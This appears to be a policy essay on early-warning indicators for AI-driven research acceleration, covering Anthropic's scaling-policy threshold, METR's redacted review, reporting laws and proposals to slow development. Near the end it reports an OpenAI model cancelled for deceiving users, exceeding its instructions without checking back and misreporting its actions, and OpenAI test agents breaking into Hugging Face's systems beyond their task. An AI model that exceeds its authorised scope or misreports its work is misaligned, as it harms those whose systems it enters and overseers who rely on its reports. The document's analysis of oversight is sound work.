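Climate science provides the hardest test of this idea. In 2010 Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to rebuild the record of land temperatures from scratch. He had criticised earlier climate research and took seriously the sceptics' complaints that scientists had picked convenient weather stations, that growing cities had warmed the thermometers, and that many stations were badly placed. A foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist whose money also supported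 groups opposed to climate policy, gave Muller's project $150,000.

Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman with a popular sceptical blog, had organised volunteers to photograph badly placed American weather stations. In March 2011 he wrote that he was prepared to accept whatever the project found, even if it proved him wrong.

In October Muller's team announced that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the 1950s, much as earlier studies had found, and that badly placed stations made no real difference to the trend. Watts rejected the result. He complained that the team had publicised its papers before peer review, and that it had analysed sixty years of data when his survey of stations covered only thirty.

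Both complaints had some merit. The period matters, for example, because a station that stands beside a car park today may have stood in a field in 1955. But Watts had made his promise without naming a period or a standard of publication, so he could add both after seeing the result. With a written agreement, he would have had to raise them in March, when Muller could still have run the thirty-year comparison as well.

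Muller's own change of mind is the best documented. In 2012 he called himself a converted sceptic and concluded that humans had caused almost all of the warming. Many other sceptics replied that they had never doubted the warming, only its cause, which the 2011 papers had not examined. Judith Curry, a climatologist on the team, publicly disputed Muller's suggestion that the results should end scepticism. It is hard to tell how many ordinary doubters he persuaded, because public opinion about climate also changes with the weather and the economy.

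Muller's conversion suggests that people find a result harder to reject when they have done the work themselves. Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported that beliefs had shifted, but none thought the results favoured the other side, and the three researchers knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. Almost all the scholars would still take part in another adversarial collaboration.

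### A model agreement

A designer can draft a list of the main disputes from published interviews, without months of meetings, and the two sides can then argue over the draft. *Why They Disagree* (2025) extracts the main disputes about AI risk from podcast interviews and finds that they mostly concern causes and forecasts rather than moral values.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years and her opponent thinks the chance is 60 percent. They might sign the following agreement.

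| Term | Text |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of 100 freelance projects, each worth 10 to 40 hours of a professional's time, that one AI system completes unaided to a standard a paying client would accept |
| Threshold | 50 percent |
| Data source | Projects that a named testing group buys after both sides sign, and keeps secret; graders do not know who did the work |
| Conditions | Any system on public sale, at no more than the professional's fee, with every attempt reported |
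| Date | Testing in December 2028, result by 31 January 2029 |
| Close results | Between 40 and 60 percent, the group tests 100 more projects and the combined score decides |
| Judge | One person chosen by each side and a third chosen by those two; the majority decides |
| If AI reaches 50 percent | The sceptic says: "I thought this unlikely. I have moved from 5 to 25 percent." Her opponent says: "I have moved from 60 to 75 percent." |
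| If it does not | The sceptic says: "I have moved from 5 to 3 percent." Her opponent says: "I expected this to happen. I have moved from 60 to 38 percent." |
| Changes | Only in writing, with both signatures, before testing starts |

Each person's promised changes in belief have to be consistent with what they believe now. The sceptic gives AI a 10 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and she has promised to move to 25 percent if it does and to about 3 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average about 5 percent, which is her present belief. If she had promised to jump to 60 percent, that case alone would contribute 6 percent to the average, more than her present belief, and the judge could point out the contradiction before anyone signed.

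Agreeing on the public statements in advance is useful because summaries can also cause disputes. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog had made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI overtaking them, when the full report was more guarded. The company has an interest in that question, but it would have had less to complain about if it had approved the wording first.

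Isch and colleagues' respondents recommend a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement that works almost like a contract. No court would enforce an agreement about early-warning indicators, so the sceptic could break her word, as Watts did, and the only penalty would be that everyone could read what she had signed.

The people most likely to dismiss a warning are the least likely to sign an agreement on what would count as one. Isch and colleagues heard only from scholars whose projects had finished or nearly finished, and they suspect that people with weak theories avoid such projects. A company that would lose billions from a warning has a strong reason not to sign. A sceptic who does sign speaks only for herself, so the designer could look for several signatories with different followings, including someone AI companies' investors listen to.

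Even an honest agreement may leave most of the dispute unresolved. In the example, the two people start 55 points apart and would still be 50 points apart if AI reached the threshold. A minister can choose whom to believe without the two agreeing, but she needs to know that the sceptic called the result unlikely, saw it happen, and now thinks the danger five times as probable as before. A single test in December 2028 wouldn't help if AI changed abruptly in 2027, so the group should repeat it every few months with new projects.

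## Who measures, who checks and who announces

Only the AI companies hold the data needed to measure AI research automation. In 2026 Anthropic set its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, took the measurements, decided which evidence outsiders could publish, and announced the result in a document for investors.

### The wording of the threshold

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models. The change notes published with the policy (Anthropic, 2026) show how its threshold for automated research developed. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

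Version 3.0 of the policy followed on 24 February. Under its new threshold, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. The second is much easier to reach, because if 60 percent of research depends on labour, doubling what researchers produce makes research as a whole only 1.4 times faster. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified that Anthropic meant the rate at which AI systems improve.

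*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the wording in force since July, in version 3.4. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. It compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company can also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but Anthropic does not think it is close to that.

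The July wording is more careful than February's, but outsiders would find it harder to apply. They can estimate from public benchmarks how fast AI progressed from 2018 to 2024, but only Anthropic can estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI's help, and even Anthropic has to guess. The company logged its changes publicly, but it was still rewriting the threshold when its own measurements were getting close to it.

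### Two versions of one report

Anthropic assesses its own models in published risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence.

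The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

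METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. At that pace, progress that previously took two years would take one year and six days. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Few people noticed the wording at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most coverage led instead with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. Anthropic also disclosed the eleven-month filter failure in that headline in its own report. A company that volunteers something so embarrassing is probably not trying to hide all bad news. Still, someone who read only the public version in August would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

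### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR neither requested nor was given the chance to try the unreleased models.

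Its report of 5 November gives several estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 than they did from March 2024 until then.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
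| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the main estimate look firmer than it is. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the estimate is lower when it includes all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

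Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so a model that Anthropic never released could still count. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the trend afterwards. The newer internal models make that reading harder to defend.

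METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra pace. On the main estimate, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is less than a doubling, but under the policy, automation need only account for a substantial part of a doubling. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

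### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered but could not show what had been removed. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving, an analysis of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

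METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

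The reason has some merit, because a rival would learn a lot from a record of which methods had produced the largest gains, and faster rivals would bring the danger closer for everyone. But a company could give the same reason for removing a figure that was merely awkward, and readers could not tell the difference. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

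Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had to omit almost nothing important to its conclusions. METR was assessing whether AI agents might go out of control inside the companies, which it could discuss without describing how anyone trains a model. Companies also become more willing to share after a rival does. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December in response to OpenAI's, noting that labs rarely share such data.

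However, a stricter rule might have backfired. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and gave more than METR had expected. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would probably have shown it less.

### Had Anthropic crossed it?

Within nine days, readers could find five different answers to that question, three of them from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
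| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | It had plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra | It has already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

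METR's position comes from a second report, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. "Plausible" and "probably not" are compatible, but newspapers could base opposite headlines on them.

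Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the published findings with the policy. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast, and METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. This seemed to Cotra to meet both of the policy's main conditions.

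She also works out how much faster the researchers must have become. Capability depends on training compute as well as on methods, so methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour for finding better methods, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times faster. Easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

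Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal emoji polls on Slack. That fits Cotra's figure, but Anthropic had earlier estimated that a doubling takes a fortyfold gain, so 12 times would fall well short. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, since the programmers in its 2025 trial had felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

There are also reasons to be more cautious than Cotra is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts that the central finding is significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. In the same month, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models too.

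If METR's interval for AECI follows a lopsided bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly a 40 percent chance that growth had at least doubled. This estimate leaves out the other ways of analysing the data and everything METR saw but could not publish. A 40 percent chance is too low to justify announcing that the threshold has been crossed, but under the cost-loss rule it justifies any precaution that costs less than 40 percent of the loss it would prevent. Much of the argument over whether the figure was 1.9 or 2 therefore mattered less than it seemed to.

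### Faults in the design

Anthropic assessed itself while preparing to sell shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the first version of the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Crossing the threshold looks like success to an investor who believes in that plan, but like danger to a regulator. Anthropic therefore had reasons both to exaggerate the acceleration and to play it down, and an outsider cannot correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

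Tom's Hardware observed that the figures Anthropic released in June were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. AP (2026) considered METR's findings significant partly because most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from AI companies.

People can also argue indefinitely about the baseline rate of progress. If a capability index rises by 19 points in a year, the acceleration factor is 1.9 with a baseline of 10 points a year, but 1.4 with a baseline of 13.5. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. If AI was already helping with research during the baseline period, the acceleration would look smaller.

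Reasoning models further complicate the choice of baseline. Epoch AI found that capabilities have grown roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others, and METR's baseline period includes the months when Anthropic switched to reasoning models. A baseline of only reasoning models would probably give a lower factor. A baseline from 2018 to 2024, as in version 3.0, would probably give a higher factor, and Anthropic might then have passed a doubling without AI doing much of the research. Anthropic could have prevented most of this argument by publishing in February the rate it would count as normal, with the models and formula used to calculate it.

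The public cannot see the evidence, and the words "observe or expect" make the determination even harder to check because they allow it to rest on a forecast about future models. Including expected acceleration is sensible, since the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time benchmarks show it. But Anthropic has not revealed which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A better rule would set separate thresholds for measured and expected acceleration, and require Anthropic to publish the forecast behind the second so that people could later check it.

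A share prospectus was also an odd place to announce this. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people learned from a paragraph in the prospectus that the company had met one of its most important safety thresholds. At Pinatubo, by contrast, one person could set the alert level, and everybody knew where to look for it.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. One advantage of such filings is that American companies are liable for misleading statements in them, which gives their lawyers a strong reason to be exact. Safety reports should carry a similar liability.

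### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how the company divides its computing power. Having several organisations would help because their disagreements, like the one within METR's team about the doubling, would show readers how much depends on judgment.

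An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests what makes outside checks honest. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors randomly assigned to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and they knew that others might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59 percent did. The new auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

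METR took no fee, so a central fund would change little in its case. But it depends on companies for access, and it admits that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Halfway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

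A company would have less power over its evaluators if someone else chose them and guaranteed that they could return. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and will elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is more independent than management but less independent than the fund in Gujarat.

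The same trust, or preferably somebody outside the company, could also rule on redactions. The reviewer would read both versions of a report and judge whether publishing each removed passage would help a rival, and whether the public version leaves the same impression as the private one. In August, such a reviewer could have objected to "not yet by a factor of two" before publication, whereas METR's objection appeared twelve weeks after it.

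### Government institutes

A government institute could read the unredacted evidence without passing it to competitors. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models before release, and governments have long experience of keeping commercial and military secrets. An institute could publicly confirm or dispute METR's conclusion, which would be informative even if the evidence stayed secret.

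These institutes have relied on voluntary agreements, however, so a company can decline to answer questions it dislikes. A legislature can compel answers, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could bring out the full report and whatever else the company knows. That might work once, but an indicator needs a reading every few months, and members of Congress would have to agree to ask each time.

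Governments also change what their institutes are for. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that June. Both institutes kept testing, but a body whose priorities depend on the current minister may stop measuring something just as it becomes important.

### Reporting laws

Legal duties would make reporting less dependent on goodwill. The three best-known sets of rules, as first adopted, cover incidents and released models better than they cover AI used inside a company.

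| Rules | Main duties for large developers | Gaps for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The company makes the assessment, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | It takes effect only in January 2027, and a faster pace of research is not an incident |
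| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of the most capable models, in some cases with outside evaluation | Signing is voluntary, and the law behind the code exempts research before a model reaches the market |

California's SB 53 comes closest to what an early-warning indicator needs, because it explicitly covers internal use. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company whose research pace had doubled could honestly report that this risk was low. METR similarly concluded that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low and that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. SB 53 would require only the first conclusion to be reported to the state.

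The European rules have a different gap, because an internal model can speed up research for months without ever reaching the European market. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in August that it had an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. The code does ask companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, so a company that took the code seriously would probably mention such a model anyway.

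None of the three requires a company to report an acceleration factor. A legislature could add that duty in a short clause. Each large developer would report every quarter how fast one standard capability index had grown, compared with a baseline written into the rule. The index would include the developer's unreleased models from the day most staff can use them. Companies would object that this reveals how far ahead they are. The regulator could address this by publishing only the growth rate, which would show how fast a company's capabilities were improving without revealing their level.

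Other rules could also copy SB 53's provision on redaction. A company may remove trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later check whether the redactions in a disputed report were justified. Anthropic and METR could adopt the five-year rule without waiting for a law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest mistakes.

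### Pressure on official measurers

Moving the measurement to a public body replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The bureau routinely revises its figures because many employers answer the survey late, though these revisions were unusually large. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, although she had a fixed four-year term, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

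An AI office would also be accused of changing its figures for political reasons, since it too would have to revise them. The estimate for Anthropic, for example, rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 within weeks as newer models came in. The accusation would be harder to make if the office published a timetable for revisions and the size of revision it normally expected.

Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistics agency, revised the country's 2009 deficit upwards to 15.4 percent of GDP. The EU's statistics office accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and a court convicted him of breach of duty for publishing them without his board's approval. Few officials would want to announce that an AI threshold had been crossed if they expected similar treatment.

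Argentina's government took control of the country's inflation figures in 2007. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that inflation averaged about 20 percent a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official rate was about 8 percent. He could expose the official figure because the prices were public. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun AECI, so a false reading could go uncorrected for years. At least two bodies that answer to different people, such as a government institute and a private evaluator, should therefore have the same access to the data. Each should publish its own estimate on a date fixed in advance, before seeing the others'.

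## Attaching actions to a warning

Even if two independent bodies publish matching estimates, a warning achieves little unless someone has already decided what to do about it. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if an indicator reaches a stated threshold. AI companies have made such promises since 2023, and the few cases so far suggest that the companies act on them when doing so requires little sacrifice.

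### What the first commitments were for

Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI in 2016, worked with METR on the first company policies and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes three aims for these policies. The first was to make companies hurry to build protections by having them say in advance which ones a model with certain abilities would need to be safe. The second was to let regulators later require whatever had worked. The third was to bring companies, officials and researchers closer to agreement about the risks.

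METR's original proposal included an escape clause, as it never aimed to make one company stop while others carried on. A company could continue if it thought its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had run out of other ways to prevent them. But it had to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

The policy did lead Anthropic to build some protections. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its models added little to the risk of amateurs producing chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the stronger safeguards its policy called for. These included measures to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. That took work from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes it would not have happened without a published goal. He is less sure that the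 result was worth the effort.

Anthropic could not meet the requirements of its next set of thresholds, which its staff generally understood to include protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without slowing down drastically or pausing, perhaps for years. Everyone assessing the models knew that finding a threshold had been crossed could greatly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is more credible than his defense of the calls, because it embarrasses his employer.

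He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Nine months after activating the safeguards, and after a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone during such a period would mostly seem to be crying wolf.

The February 2026 version therefore dropped the implied promise to pause. It replaced the old policy with recommendations for the whole industry, regular risk reports, and a list of safety goals that the company considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest now that a bad finding no longer has ruinous consequences. The evidence since then is mixed. During the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold, the company's public wording in August was guarded even though no pause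 depended on it, but in November it announced that it had met the threshold.

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause nine months before it might have needed it. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but replies that a rigid promise can force a company to do something that no longer makes sense. Both points seem right to me, and together they suggest that a designer should estimate what a company would have to give up when an action comes due, and ask whether it would really do so.

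### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of a test result. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its own actions.

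OpenAI gave up something of value when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had released three other models that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a worse product, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. A model that obeyed every instruction and made research ten times faster would pass both evaluations, and OpenAI would find it much harder to give up.

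Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from using the model for its own research. Jain said that OpenAI wants its internal development to be safe as well, but outsiders cannot easily check that.

### Two ways to slow down

The proposals of late 2026 would slow development at set points, before anything had gone wrong with a particular model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such weak models. Today's models are worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and that democratic countries then coordinate limits and try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

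His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself, requiring a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff into security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

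A waiting period caps how many generations of models can build on one another in a year. The cap is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The table shows how much a wait would slow the cycle if all work on the next model stopped until the wait ended. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models, so the effect would be smaller.

| Time to build a model | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 90-day wait |
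|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% | 43% |
| 10 days | 58% | 90% |

A wait therefore has the most effect in the runaway case it is meant to prevent. Even so, 26 generations a year is hardly a limit, and Amodei's longer figure is easier to defend. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model, because otherwise a company could make a stream of small updates without ever triggering the wait.

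OpenAI's Pachocki proposes a limit based on capability instead of time. Developers would agree on a level of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, and would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI would pass through that range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. An office that took quarterly readings could miss it.

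OpenAI has not yet said exactly where the limit would be or what would lift it. When Davidmanheim pointed out that companies' figures were not comparable, OpenAI staff replied that they were not making a specific proposal. So the idea is not yet an if-then commitment, because it lacks both the "if" and the "then".

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that companies would keep finding better methods while they waited at the limit. Progress could then jump when the limit ended or when a rival stole the methods. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. But Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a better basis than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

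### Rivals, enforcement and self-interest

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals will not. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models usually trail them by six to twelve months at most, as reported in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, a six-week delay uses up between 12 and 23 percent of the lead over China. The United States could keep its lead after one such delay, but probably not if it delayed every model. Amodei replies that the United States can also hold China back by other means, such as chip export controls, and that its lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

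Karnofsky doubts that companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a joint slowdown if they could trust one another. He thinks some firms not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause purely as an opportunity. If so, pausing first would not persuade them to follow, and only a law would bind them. He also wrote in February that this kind of policy would not make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic's six-week delay is a test of that prediction, though a critic might dispute Amodei's description of six weeks as substantial.

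Enforcement is difficult because a company could break most of these rules without outsiders noticing. Evaluators embedded in the company would help, much as bank supervisors do when they work alongside a bank's staff. Competitors may also need government support to agree on limits legally. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose many co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, warns that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one. A rule with published thresholds would make such favouritism easier to spot.

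Each company also has reasons to prefer its own proposal. A capability limit stops the leader first, while a waiting period applies to everyone and leaves the leader ahead. Measured by loss per token, Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's staff say they could easily adjust for this. Amodei also supports blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, which weakens the suspicion about his motives.

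Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have decided that the delay would cost little, though share prices can move for many reasons on a single day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the deeper complaint that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to set a good example, which makes its rivals race too. Amodei admits that a company at the front speeds up the field, but says it also has more influence over how others behave. Mowshowitz answers that a company can set an example from second place.

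### What governments have offered

Governments have so far offered principles and ways to share information. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages the industry to adopt measures similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other.

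On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 is a good place to seek such an agreement because it includes both the United States and China. Disclosure would give an early-warning office more to measure, but none of the four themes sets a point at which anyone would have to slow down. Britain could propose such a point, and a shared definition of the acceleration factor would be a modest start.

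### Can incidents do the job instead?

Some people expect governments to act only after a warning shot, a harmful or alarming incident that shows a danger before its worst form arrives. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers in AI governance have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to an effective response. The table applies them to this incident.

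| Condition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Met: it happened |
| It comes early enough | Probably met: Amodei feared far worse within 6 to 12 months |
| It makes a vivid impression | Not met: nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small |
| It is sudden | Partly met: similar but milder incidents occurred at other companies |
| It surprises people | Partly met: some researchers had predicted such behaviour |
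| People blame AI for it | Met: the agents acted outside their instructions |
| It turns people against further AI development | Partly met: it helped to persuade Amodei, but much of the response was better security |
| A response is ready | Partly met: companies could admit evaluators at once, but no law was ready |

The lack of vividness probably mattered most. When an attack shut down a fuel pipeline in the southeastern United States in 2021, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security field.

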